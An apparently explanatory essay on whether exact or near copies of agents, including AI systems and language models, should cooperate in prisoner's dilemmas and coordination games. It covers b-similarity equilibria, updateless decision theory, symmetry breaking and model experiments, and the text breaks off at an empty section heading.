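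With Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 if the other player cooperates but by only 1 if the other defects. The players therefore shift gradually from defection to cooperation as b rises. They always defect if b is below 0.25, always cooperate if it is above two-thirds, and cooperate with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b) in between. If b is 0.5, for example, they cooperate two-thirds of the time.

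It would be hard to work out b by comparing two programs' code, because changing a single character can reverse a program's decision and rewriting thousands of lines can leave it the same. Past agreement is not a reliable guide either, since two programs that defect against everyone always agree.

Even if an agent knew b, she would need a reason to take it into account. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition relies partly on evidential reasoning, which a causal theorist would reject. They offer the definition mainly as a description of how AI agents behave and leave open whether ideally rational agents would follow it.

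### Many near-copies

Small differences could matter more when many agents have to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the players can lose in a b-similarity equilibrium, compared with any other strategy that they could all follow. If there are n players, each pair has the same b, and a player's highest and lowest possible payoffs differ by D, then each player loses at most

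D × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹).

To see why, suppose a player considers switching to the best common strategy. With probability bⁿ⁻¹, all n − 1 others join her and she gets the best common payoff. Otherwise, she gets at worst D less than that. In equilibrium she can't gain by switching, so her current payoff must be at least the average of these two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

With two players and b at 0.99, each loses at most 1 percent of D. With 100 players, 0.99 to the 99th power is about 0.37, so each could lose up to 63 percent of D. If payoffs ranged from 0 to 100 and the best common strategy gave everyone 80, the theorem would guarantee each player only about 17. To keep the possible loss among 100 players below 10 percent of D, b would have to be about 0.999.

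This is an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be smaller. In the public goods game, each of n players can keep one unit or contribute it to a common pot. Every player then receives an equal share of α times the pot, where 1 < α < n. Each contributed unit returns only α/n to the player who gave it, so a selfish player who expects nobody to follow her keeps her unit.

Full contribution is the only b-similarity equilibrium in this game if b is above (n − α)/(α(n − 1)). With α at 1.5, this threshold is 0.5 for three players and only about 0.66 for 100, so 100 players with b at 0.99 all contribute. Each of them gives up 1 unit, but gets back 0.015 from it and expects about 1.47 from the others who contribute with her. Cooperation holds up well here because every additional contributor helps, even if some of the others don't contribute.

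The loss can come close to the limit when cooperation fails unless everyone takes part. In Bob Wolf's button game, if anyone pushes the button, those who hold back get nothing. Suppose that 100 near-copies play, that pushing pays $100, and that everyone gets $250 if nobody pushes. If they all intend to push and one of them considers holding back, the others all join her with probability 0.37. She therefore expects about $92 from holding back, compared with $100 from pushing. Everyone pushing is an equilibrium even though b is 0.99, and it leaves each player with $150 less than if nobody had pushed. Everyone holding back is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what the players initially intended.

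In other games, near-copies do almost as well as exact copies. In Kundu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and loses 10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. Exact copies always swerve. If b is 0.99, each driver goes straight about once in 2,000 games, because there is a small chance the other will not copy the move.

Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium unless the players are exact copies or entirely independent. Kundu and colleagues give an example that resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie scores 1, a win scores 2 and a loss scores −2. Since a tie scores more than the average of a win and a loss, players who are at all similar would rather settle on one move than choose at random. But once they have settled on a move, each would gain by switching to the one that beats it, as long as there is some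 chance that the other won't switch too.

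## Whether cooperation survives different experiences

Copies with identical code can still make different choices, because copies that run for long in different places rarely receive the same inputs. They see different rooms, hear different news and may be in different positions in the game. Some of these differences barely affect the case for cooperation, but others can remove it.

### Four ways for identical code to diverge

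The mildest difference between the twins' experiences is one that is irrelevant to the dilemma, such as the colour of the room. If one twin's room is blue and the other's is red, the function they share receives different inputs and could in principle return different answers. But if the twins ignore the colour when reasoning about the dilemma, they will still choose alike, and each twin's choice remains excellent evidence of the other's.

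Even the colour of a room can become relevant, though. Suppose that 99 percent of a large population of copies wake in blue rooms and 1 percent in red ones, and that random pairs play once with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If everyone cooperates, everyone gets 2. If only the copies in red rooms defect, they average 2.98 and the copies in blue rooms average 1.98. A copy who sees red walls has learned that she belongs to a minority that could profit by exploiting the majority. Copies in blue rooms have no such opportunity, because they would average only 1.02 if they all defected. Copies who chose a policy before seeing their rooms would cooperate in both colours, because defecting on red lowers the population's average from 2 to 1.99.

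An input can also reveal an agent's role, such as whether she loses or gains. The copies may then have opposite interests from that point on, even if they agree about every fact.

Copies can also receive different evidence about the world. Suppose one twin reads a reliable notice that the bank has failed and that money sent to her copy will never arrive. She has no reason to send any, even if her copy, who has seen no notice, still does. They act differently, but cooperation hasn't broken down, because both would have agreed in advance to send money only if it could arrive. Evidence about the other copy is more troublesome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a light that signals to one twin that the other has already chosen. She may start thinking that her own choice can no longer matter, a thought her copy never had. If she cooperates anyway, her choice may be weaker evidence that her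 copy, who saw no light, also cooperated.

Finally, experience can change the agent itself, because learning changes how it decides. Copies that learn from different data will eventually have different decision procedures and perhaps different goals. They are then much like programs whose code differed from the start, except that they know exactly what they had in common when they separated.

### The payer and the receiver

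A copy that learns its role can lose its reason to cooperate, even if its code stays the same. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two copies will be the payer. The payer can give up $100 so that the other copy gains $10,000. The other copy makes no decision, and each copy cares only about its own money.

Before the toss, each copy is equally likely to have either role. Each expects ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars if their policy is to pay, and nothing if it is to refuse. After the toss, the payer knows that paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing.

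| | Asked before the copying | Asked after the copying, before the toss | Asked after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | commits to paying | won't commit | refuses |
| **EDT with updating** | commits to paying | commits to paying | refuses |
| **UDT** | pays | pays | pays |

The CDT row assumes that the original cares equally about both of her future copies, or about whichever one she will become. Before the copying, she commits to paying because her commitment would cause both copies to pay. Once the copies are in separate rooms, a copy that commits would lose $50 on average and would not bind the other, so it declines even though the coin has not landed.

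Before the toss, an EDT agent would commit, because her commitment is evidence that her copy is doing the same. After the toss, she may still be certain that her copy would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. But her copy is now the receiver and has no decision to make, so however similar the two are, paying is no longer evidence that she will receive money herself.

A UDT agent pays because that policy was best from her starting viewpoint, as long as she valued each copy's money equally at that point. If the original had cared only about the copy labelled A, and the copies could see their labels, the best policy would have been for B to pay and A to refuse. That policy is worth $5,000 to A and costs B $50 on average.

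An agent who refuses to pay can be consistent. In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), one reader pointed out that philosophers have a theory of planning, called sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will later do and plans around it. Such an agent foresees that she would refuse, so she never makes a plan she later abandons. Dai answered that she would still turn herself into an agent who pays if she could do so before the toss.

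In a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gives a similar example of an egoist who is about to be copied and has the same reason to become some other kind of agent first.

The post itself describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- It could value only its own perceptions.
- It could contain a fixed and detailed description of itself and value what happens to whoever fits it.
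- It could start by caring about everyone, and stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observations.

The payer is easiest to understand as an agent whose concern narrows in this last way. She cares about both copies until she learns her role, and then only about herself. Dai notes that an AI of this kind, if it could redesign itself, would lock in the values it had at that moment. A payer who did this after the toss would keep refusing to pay. A human might instead regard the narrowing as a mistake and want to undo it. Restoring the values she had just before the toss would give her a reason to pay again, but if she went back to those she had before her first observation, she would not be selfish at all. Dai does not know which response is right.

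A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* is more confident. The commenter compares selfishness between copies to repeatedly abandoning long-term plans for immediate rewards, and thinks a rational agent would always commit in advance to caring about her copies. This is good advice for an agent who hasn't yet learned her role, but it doesn't give the payer a selfish reason to follow it now.

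Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, cost and prize. Agents who update also refuse to pay in that problem once they have seen how the coin landed, while a UDT agent pays.

But the payer's copy is a real agent in another room who receives $10,000, whereas in counterfactual mugging only the agent herself would have gained, in an outcome that did not occur. So a payer who values a dollar for her copy at more than one cent of her own money has a reason to pay under all three theories. Ordinary concern for others gives the agent in counterfactual mugging no such reason.

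In both cases, paying breaks William MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring her to choose the best one. Cooperating in the original twins' dilemma does not break it, because neither twin knows in advance what her copy will do. Someone can therefore believe that exact copies should cooperate and still think the payer should keep her $100.

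### Negotiating over the gains

Agents who want to cooperate may still disagree about the terms. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) starts with copies that have nothing to disagree about. In one example, someone tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent if the coin lands heads, or two copies in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

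If the copies all serve a common cause, buying at a price of x pounds is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 to that cause, so they should buy whenever the price is below about 67 pence. If they instead want the average copy to do well, the limit is 50 pence. To decide, the copies need to know only that they will all decide alike and how much they care about one another. They don't have to agree on how likely tails is, given that they exist, which philosophers have long disputed.

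Armstrong thinks the argument for cooperation is strong when agents and their strategies are identical, because they cannot expect to gain at each other's expense. Agents who differ can expect such gains, so they also have to settle who gets most of the benefit. He concludes that they face a negotiation rather than a simple decision.

Suppose copy 1 can give up $100 to bring copy 2 $300, while copy 2 can give up $100 to bring copy 1 $10,000. If both always pay, copy 1 gains $9,900 and copy 2 gains $200. If copy 1 always pays but copy 2 pays only one time in twenty, copy 1 gains $400 on average and copy 2 gains $295. Each copy does better under either arrangement than if neither ever pays, but copy 1 prefers the first and copy 2 prefers the second, so they would negotiate over which to adopt. If they had chosen a policy before learning their roles, both would have wanted to pay every time,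 since that gives the largest total. Two agents who were never together in that position have no obvious starting point for the negotiation.

Armstrong's theory begins with a "linking", a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two agents who believe it will both cooperate. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because an agent who believes it expects to exploit the other by defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false.

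Agents who follow anthropic decision theory can cooperate without being exact copies. Each accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would also accept it, then chooses the best act given that linking. Armstrong imagines that each coupon buyer has an independent 50 percent chance of liking the coupon's colour and valuing it at 5 pence more. At any price below 67 pence or above 72 pence, the buyers can safely assume that they will choose alike. At 68 pence they can't, because buyers who assumed it would buy only if they liked the colour. They have to decide without the assumption, and neither buys.

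This suits copies with slightly different tastes, and Armstrong gives another reason why copies are better placed than strangers to cooperate. Copies have a common ancestor, the program that existed before the copying, and that ancestor would want them to accept every linking that helps them cooperate. But his principle that agents can bind their later selves makes an exception for selfish copies, whose preferences differ once they are separate, so it does not apply to a payer who cares only about her own money.

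Armstrong says that the theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, way to divide the gains. He assumes that one exists because his own examples don't need it. He also leaves aside linkings that are likely but not certain, which copies with different experiences would usually have to rely on.

### How much to ignore

Updateless decision theory (UDT) seems to avoid the negotiation, because copies who judge policies from a viewpoint they once shared will rank those policies the same way. But they must choose the same viewpoint and agree on how much of their later knowledge to ignore.

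Suppose the coin in the payer example is heavily weighted, so that the copy labelled A has a 99.5 percent chance of becoming the payer. Consider a policy under which either copy would pay if chosen. If A ignores the result of the toss but remembers her label, the policy is worth −$49.50 to her. On the same basis, it is worth $9,949.50 to B. If A ignores her label too, it is worth $4,950 to her. A therefore rejects the policy when she takes her label into account and accepts it when she doesn't, although the code, the coin and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

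It is also unclear how far back an agent should go. Carlsmith points out that someone's childhood viewpoint might include a religion she has since rejected. The right viewpoint may even be one nobody ever held, because an agent facing Omega needs to know the rules of the game, which she may have learned only today, while ignoring a fact she learned years ago.

Soto argues that updateless agents with different beliefs may settle on different policies and fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of information. He wrote that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because learning just means responding to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said his concern was that an agent still has to decide which of its later actions should depend on which information. If its actions depend on too little information, it will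 respond badly to what happens, and if they depend on too much, others can exploit it. The best balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and the agent must choose before it can find out whether those beliefs were any good.

Copies have an advantage here, since their beliefs were identical when they separated. If their program contains a rule to evaluate policies using their beliefs at the moment of copying, and neither copy has changed the rule, they will use the same viewpoint. But any mistaken belief they held at that moment would affect both.

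The cost of never updating is easier to see when one coin toss is used repeatedly. Suppose the payer learns her role, and the organisers return every week for a year and repeat the offer, still based on the original toss. Judged from before the toss, each payment is as good a bargain as the first, so a UDT payer pays every time. By the end of the year she has given up $5,200 and her copy has gained $520,000. Someone who approved of the first payment may have doubts by the fortieth.

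One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which agents update on their own calculations but not on what they observe. They would then avoid committing before they had thought properly, but could still cooperate in more ordinary cases. The reader accepted that they would lose money in puzzles where a digit of pi is used in place of a coin toss. Soto replied that there may be no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might not accept the compromise. The second objection is less serious for copies, because they can share the rule. But if one copy has had more time to think than the other, they will have completed different calculations, and their viewpoints will differ again.

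Soto also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. When a program gets better at the board game Go, humans become easier for it to beat, but its own copy does not. Similarly, smarter agents may find better ways both to coordinate and to get a little more than their share. He accepts that the gains in coordination might outweigh the gains in exploitation, but sees no good argument that they must.

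### Consulting a smaller procedure

Another proposal is that two copies that have learned different things could each consult a smaller procedure built only from what they still know in common. The procedure would work out what both should do, and each copy would let the answer guide its action. This avoids having to find one correct viewpoint. The procedure would not be either copy's whole decision algorithm, and the copies could build a different one for each group of agents they needed to coordinate with.

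Suppose two copies have worked separately for a month, one on chemistry and the other on tax law, before they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both know what program they were a month ago, how long they have been apart and what the payoffs are. They can give these facts to the procedure and leave out the chemistry and the tax law. Since the facts describe a symmetrical situation and both copies will follow the procedure's answer, its answer is to cooperate. Each copy can run the procedure separately, without knowing what the other has learned.

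The facts that the copies put into the procedure must be common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. If one copy includes a fact that the other leaves out, they run the procedure on different inputs. They must also build the procedure in the same way and run it for the same number of steps, which can be no more than the copy with less computing power can run.

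The copies must also keep enough information to reach a decision. If they leave out too much, the procedure may have no clear description of what either of them wants, but if they leave out too little, their disagreement may return. In the payer example, if both copies saw the coin land and knew that the other saw it, it would be common knowledge who the payer is. A procedure that used all their common knowledge would include this fact, and could recommend paying only if it also had a rule for weighing one copy's money against the other's. The copies would need to have agreed on that rule earlier, or to have some other reason to accept it. Common knowledge therefore cannot replace the fair division that Armstrong's theory is missing.

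Finally, each copy has to follow the procedure's answer even when its private knowledge gives it a reason not to. The payer could run the procedure, learn that it recommends paying, and keep her $100. An EDT agent in the chemist's position may still cooperate, because her following the procedure is evidence that the tax lawyer follows it too. The payer gains no such evidence, because her copy has no choice to make. For selfish agents, a shared procedure is therefore more useful when both still have a choice than when only one does.

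### Twins light-years apart

Distance alone makes no difference to any of these arguments. In Carlsmith's main example, the agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it perfectly and give both systems exactly the same inputs in a simulated room with a whiteboard. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are so far apart that no signal could arrive before both have chosen, yet whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to defect here and that CDT, which recommends defecting, must be wrong.

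The great distance between the twins rules out only ordinary causal influence. They match because their code is deterministic, their inputs are identical and their hardware never fails. They wouldn't have to run at the same time, since a copy stored for a century would write the same words if it were then given the same inputs. Identical inputs would be hard to maintain outside a simulation. A copy that stayed on during a long journey would see different stars, receive different messages and develop different faults from its twin.

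Carlsmith doesn't think the argument needs a perfect match. If the copying introduced small errors, or if one twin had a blue hat and the other a red one, an agent might no longer control what appears on the distant whiteboard, but the twins could still be very likely to press the same button. He admits the case for cooperating feels weaker once the match is imperfect. If the twins practised with play money and acted on whims, even small psychological differences might soon lead them to choose differently. But an agent with a million dollars at stake needs to know how strongly the choices are linked when the money is real, and both twins then have good reason to think carefully.

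How long cooperation lasts would depend on how quickly the copies change and on the payoffs. Suppose, for illustration, that each year each copy has a 1 percent chance of changing so much that its choice is no longer evidence about the other's. Until then they match exactly, and neither can tell whether a change has happened. The probability that the link survives n years is 0.99 to the power of 2n. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an EDT agent cooperates only if this probability is above one half, so she would cooperate for 34 years. With Carlsmith's payoffs the probability only has to be above one in a thousand, so she would cooperate for 343 years. If the copies were ten light-years apart, a question and its answer would take 20 years, so in the first case they would have time to check on each other only once.

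A copy's goals can change as well as its reasoning. In one of Carlsmith's variations, the authorities alter the copy's values so that it wants to make paperclips, while the original wants to create flourishing utopias. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices are correlated enough and both gain enough from it. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to distant civilisations that were never copies of one another. If an agent takes their values into account, it is more likely that some of them take the agent's values into account too.

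Copies that have been apart for centuries would have to cooperate partly by guesswork. Each knows what the other wanted when they separated, but the other may no longer value it. Each would also have to guess what terms the other considers fair. They could most safely rely on the program they started with, including any rule it contained for dealing with each other later, provided that neither has rewritten it.

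## Copies that must do different things

Copies that all want the same outcome have no reason to defect, but they can still fail because they act alike. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two identical self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis score 2 as a team if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. If they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they drive to the same place and leave one group behind. More reasoning doesn't help, because both taxis reach the same conclusion.

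### The best lottery

Copies with nothing to tell them apart can split two tasks only by randomising. Suppose each copy independently takes the first task with probability q and otherwise takes the second. They succeed if they take different tasks, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is highest when q is one half, where it is also one half. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use this calculation in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to prove that two agents that share a policy cannot solve the problem reliably. Agents with separate policies can, because they can learn to take different tasks.

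Fu and colleagues also define a version with n agents and n tasks, in which every task needs exactly one agent. There are n! ways to assign the agents to the tasks. If each agent independently takes task i with probability qᵢ, each assignment has probability q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. The qᵢ add up to 1, so their product is largest when they are all equal. The best lottery therefore gives each task a probability of 1/n, and the copies succeed with probability n!/nⁿ.

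| Copies and tasks | Chance that every task gets done | Average number of tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 6.5 |

The last column shows that the lottery does much less badly when partial success counts. Ten copies almost never cover all ten tasks, but on average they cover about two-thirds of them.

The chance of success also depends on how many arrangements are acceptable. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a team that must divide into two particular halves that do different tasks. With ten agents and one shared policy, the team succeeds once in 512 attempts. If any division into two groups of five were acceptable, it would succeed about a quarter of the time.

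In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) analyse a puzzle of Hofstadter's that needs exactly one volunteer. Each of n people may send a letter, and the sender wins a large prize if nobody else sends one. If they all send a letter or all hold back, nobody wins. If everyone must follow the same random rule, the best one is to send a letter with probability 1/n. With twenty people, this produces exactly one letter about 38 percent of the time. If the twenty people instead had to fill twenty different roles, each picking one at random, they would succeed about once in 43 million attempts.

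Copies that care only about their own payoffs can also do better by acting differently, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose T is 10, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. Two cooperators get 3 each, but a defector and a cooperator average 5. If the copies can randomize independently, their best shared policy is to cooperate two-thirds of the time, averaging about 3.67 each. Kosoy (2015) notes in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* that full cooperation also fails in her theory of such games when one-sided exploitation has a higher average payoff. The twins' payoffs don't have this feature, since T + S is less than 2R.

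### Coins, messages and repeated attempts

More elaborate randomising doesn't raise the limit of one half. However many coins a copy tosses and however it uses the results, it still takes the first task with some probability q. The other copy has the same q and tosses its own coins independently, so the chance that they take different tasks is still 2q(1 − q). A coin that both can see doesn't help either, because it gives them the same information. If the copies draw their random numbers from the same seed, they make the same choice and fail every time.

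Private coins become useful once the copies can send messages. A reader discussing the post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes a standard method from distributed computing. Each copy tosses a coin several times, reads the results as a binary number and sends that number to the other copy. The copy with the smaller number takes the first task. With ten tosses each, they get the same number about once in a thousand attempts.

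The post's author replied that messages are no use to perfectly symmetrical copies, since each can work out what it would send and therefore what it would receive. Both are right, because they assume different things about the coins. Messages only let copies use a difference that already exists between their coin tosses.

Repeated attempts can replace messages if the copies see the results. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, describe two players who score only if they pick the same colour. Three colours are worth 12 points each and the fourth, red, is worth 10. If nothing distinguishes the three better colours, players who choose among them at random average only 4 points, so red is the better choice in a single round. Over many rounds, they can do better by starting with a random choice among the three. If they match, they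 stay with that colour. If they don't, each either repeats its own last choice or switches to the other's, with equal probability. In the long run they average 12 points a round. Copies that need to split two tasks can each toss a coin to choose one and toss again after each failure, which takes two rounds on average.

### Labels known in advance

Labels solve the problem completely because the shared program can assign each copy the task that matches its number, as with Dai's two labelled copies.

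Fu and colleagues tested labels in a game called Bridge. Two agents start at symmetrical positions and must swap places across a bridge that holds only one at a time, so one has to wait. At every step, they lose points according to how far they still have to go. Agents trained with one shared policy scored −0.64. When the researchers added an identity number to the policy's input, the agents reached the best possible score, −0.48, while still sharing every parameter.

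The researchers also compared the two methods on ten battles from a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft. Adding the identity number raised the win rate in nine of them, in one case from 35 to 89 percent. The gain varied widely between battles, probably because units in different positions already see different things. The researchers recommend always giving each agent some information specific to it.

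To reliably choose different tasks, copies need to know how their serial numbers relate to each other, as well as what their own numbers are. Suppose two copies have different numbers between 1 and 10, and each knows only its own. The best rule assigns the first task to five of the numbers and the second task to the other five. The copies then succeed with probability 5/9, slightly better than the 1/2 they would get by flipping coins. If each also knows the other's number, the copy with the lower number can take the first task, and they always succeed.

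Location can serve as a label. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) defines a class of problems in which agents lose nothing by sharing a policy. Roughly, swapping two agents' situations and actions must swap what happens to them. In one example, a navigation task, agents have to spread out over several landmarks. Each agent sees the scene from its own position, so the same policy can send them to different landmarks.

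Physical robots can't occupy exactly the same spot, so they usually have some difference they can use to choose different actions. Emmons and colleagues expect that software agents, such as customer service chatbots or the machines in a computing cluster, may start in identical conditions. Such copies may need someone to label them.

### Assigning roles before the copies leave

A system that sends out copies of itself can give each one a number and a job. It can also give them a general rule, such as "rank the tasks by urgency and take the one that matches your number", which covers tasks that nobody has listed. But even a general rule covers only the kinds of situation its designer foresaw. If copy 3 breaks down and the others don't find out, nobody does the third task. If someone duplicates copy 3, both copies do the third task. Copies that rank the tasks differently may choose the same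 one.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the benefit of assigning roles with two robots that reach a resource only one can use. Each robot can be cautious or aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are cautious, one of them gets it at random, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to a robot with low need. The two levels of need are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. Both robots want to maximize the team's total.

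If both robots must follow the same plan, the best one is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when it is high. This gives the team an average of about 5.04. Emmons and colleagues report 4.28, but that is an arithmetic error, since two robots that were always cautious would average 5. If a designer instead has robot 1 be aggressive whenever its need is high and robot 2 always be cautious, the average rises to 5.25. The robots could reach 5.5 if they could see each other's needs, so assigning roles closes less than half of the gap between 5.04 and 5.5.

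### When no member can do better alone

No single member of the team can improve on the best shared strategy, even when that strategy is a poor one. Emmons and colleagues prove this for games in which every player receives the same payoff and the players who share a strategy occupy interchangeable positions. In such a game, if the team can't improve a shared strategy by any small change that everyone adopts, that strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no member gains by switching alone, even to a completely different strategy.

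Suppose that one member could raise the team's payoff by switching to some act. If every member switches to that act with a small probability p, the chance that exactly one of the n members switches is about np, while the chance that two or more switch is proportional to p². When p is small enough, nearly all of the effect comes from single switches, which help the team. Everyone could therefore gain from a small shared change, which contradicts the starting assumption that no shared change would help.

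When the taxis toss fair coins, for example, they average 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other averages 1.5 whether it goes home, goes to work or tosses a coin too. A developer can't raise the score by retraining only one taxi and would have to change both.

The theorem also means that CDT permits each copy to play its part in the best shared strategy, as long as it expects the others to play theirs. But CDT may also permit much worse strategies. In another version of the taxi game, each group is so large that it needs both taxis, and the team scores 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is again a Nash equilibrium, but it is now the worst strategy the taxis could share.

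The guarantee doesn't cover several members changing at once. If one taxi starts to favour going home, even slightly, the other does better by always going to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in games with certain exact ties, the best shared strategy withstands small joint changes only if it involves no randomness.

Their example of a stable strategy has ten robots with three possible acts. If all ten choose a, they score 1. If exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, they score very slightly more than 1. Otherwise they score 0. Robots with a shared strategy could try for the higher score by each choosing randomly between b and c, but this would succeed at most 39 percent of the time, so they should all choose a. This strategy is stable because a small chance of some robots choosing b or c only lowers the score.

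To see how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five acts. When they drew the payoffs at random, the best shared strategy they found was unstable in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on the numbers of players and acts. It was always stable in games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same act.

Instability can help the taxis, since their score rises if one leans towards home and the other towards work. But exact copies that learn from the same data will lean the same way, and their score will fall. They still need some difference between them before they can take different roles.

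### Which acts count as the same

In all these examples, it is clear what it means for two copies to do the same thing. The post on the identifiability problem argues that superrationality relies on this clarity more than its supporters realise. For example, two copies each choose heads or tails in two games. In one they win if their choices match, and in the other they win if their choices differ. Copies can always win the matching game by choosing whichever word comes first in the alphabet, but they win the other game at most half the time. Swapping the names of one player's options turns either game into the other, so classical game theory treats them as the same game, even though superrational players do better in the matching game.

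Several readers replied that the games do differ for copies. One pointed out that distributed computing treats matching and differing as separate problems, called agreement and symmetry breaking. Another argued that the games look equivalent only to someone who imagines one copy choosing heads while the other chooses tails, which can't happen. The author answered that the rules can specify a payoff for each combination even if some combinations are impossible.

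A third reader suggested letting the players see their numbers, or a signal like a traffic light, so that one goes and the other stops. The author agreed that this would work but pointed out that copies with different numbers no longer have to act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Even without that guarantee, UDT agents still cooperate, as they do in the numbered rooms.

For literal copies, the objection seems answerable. "Heads" refers to the same output of the same program in both rooms, and renaming one player's options on paper doesn't change what the program does. The objection is stronger when the players' positions differ. Hofstadter's argument applies to thinkers "faced with the same situation", and Tohmé and Viglizzo show how hard that condition can be to apply. In one of their examples, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet.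 Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they go to different places. If "the same act" means going to the same place, one wants both to choose boxing and the other wants both to choose ballet, so superrationality gives no answer.

But "the same act" could also mean going to one's own favourite. The game is then symmetrical, and the best shared strategy is for each to toss a coin, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75. Both would do better by meeting at either place. Hofstadter's argument gives no reason to choose one description over the other.

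Tewolde and colleagues use a formal definition of symmetry that goes back to John Nash. A symmetry is any way of matching players with players and acts with acts that leaves all the payoffs unchanged, so one player's boxing can be matched with the other's ballet. Some games have more than one such matching. In the game that rewards different choices, one player's heads can be matched with either the other's heads or the other's tails without changing the payoffs.

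The same difficulty arises for a looser notion of similarity. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency* proposes, among other options, that two agents are linked if they tend to make the same decisions across some range of problems. Someone still has to decide which problems belong in that range and which decisions count as the same.

Agents that share a learning algorithm but not the names of their options must coordinate without those names. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) study agents that train separately and then meet for the first time. In their simplest example, two agents score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 and one is worth 0.9. Without shared names, the agents can't agree on one of the nine, so both should pull the 0.9 lever. In more complicated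 games, several strategies can be equally good but incompatible with one another. Treutlein and colleagues prove that the best algorithm then needs an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which the agents must agree on beforehand. Exact copies can get this rule from their shared program, but separately built agents would need another source.

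## What language models do when told they face a copy

Researchers can present the twins' dilemma to a language model by describing the game in a prompt and adding that the other player is a copy or reasons similarly. A developer can run many instances of a model from the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. Two instances with the same weights and the same prompt are exact copies, but they may still choose differently because each picks its words partly at random.

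### Defection as the default

Recent models nearly always defect when nothing suggests that the other player is similar to them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which answered without reasoning first. Each model was told to maximise its own points in four single-round dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

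Every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected consistently, in most cases every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in a public goods game. The average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Earlier studies had attributed defection to training models to reason at length, but Tewolde and colleagues found that models that do not reason this way defected too.

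### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues, who proposed the b-similarity equilibrium, had nine models play the same prisoner's dilemma, again with instructions to maximise their own points. In the prompt, they gave a percentage for how similarly the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem". They also told each model that each agent was independently pursuing its own points and that the other agent saw the same information.

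The percentage ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and each model made ten decisions at each step.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0, then a sharp switch to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0, then a rise over several steps to full cooperation |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0, full cooperation at 100 |
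| GPT-4o | A mixture of both acts throughout, with a slow rise |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | A rise to 70 percent at a score of 80, then a fall to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at a stated similarity somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. When the prompt left out similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so the information about similarity caused the change. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even without a number, when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

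The percentages are rough because each step had only ten decisions, which leaves standard errors of up to about 17 points. The researchers also chose mostly inexpensive models, which may behave differently from the strongest ones.

### Signs of calculation

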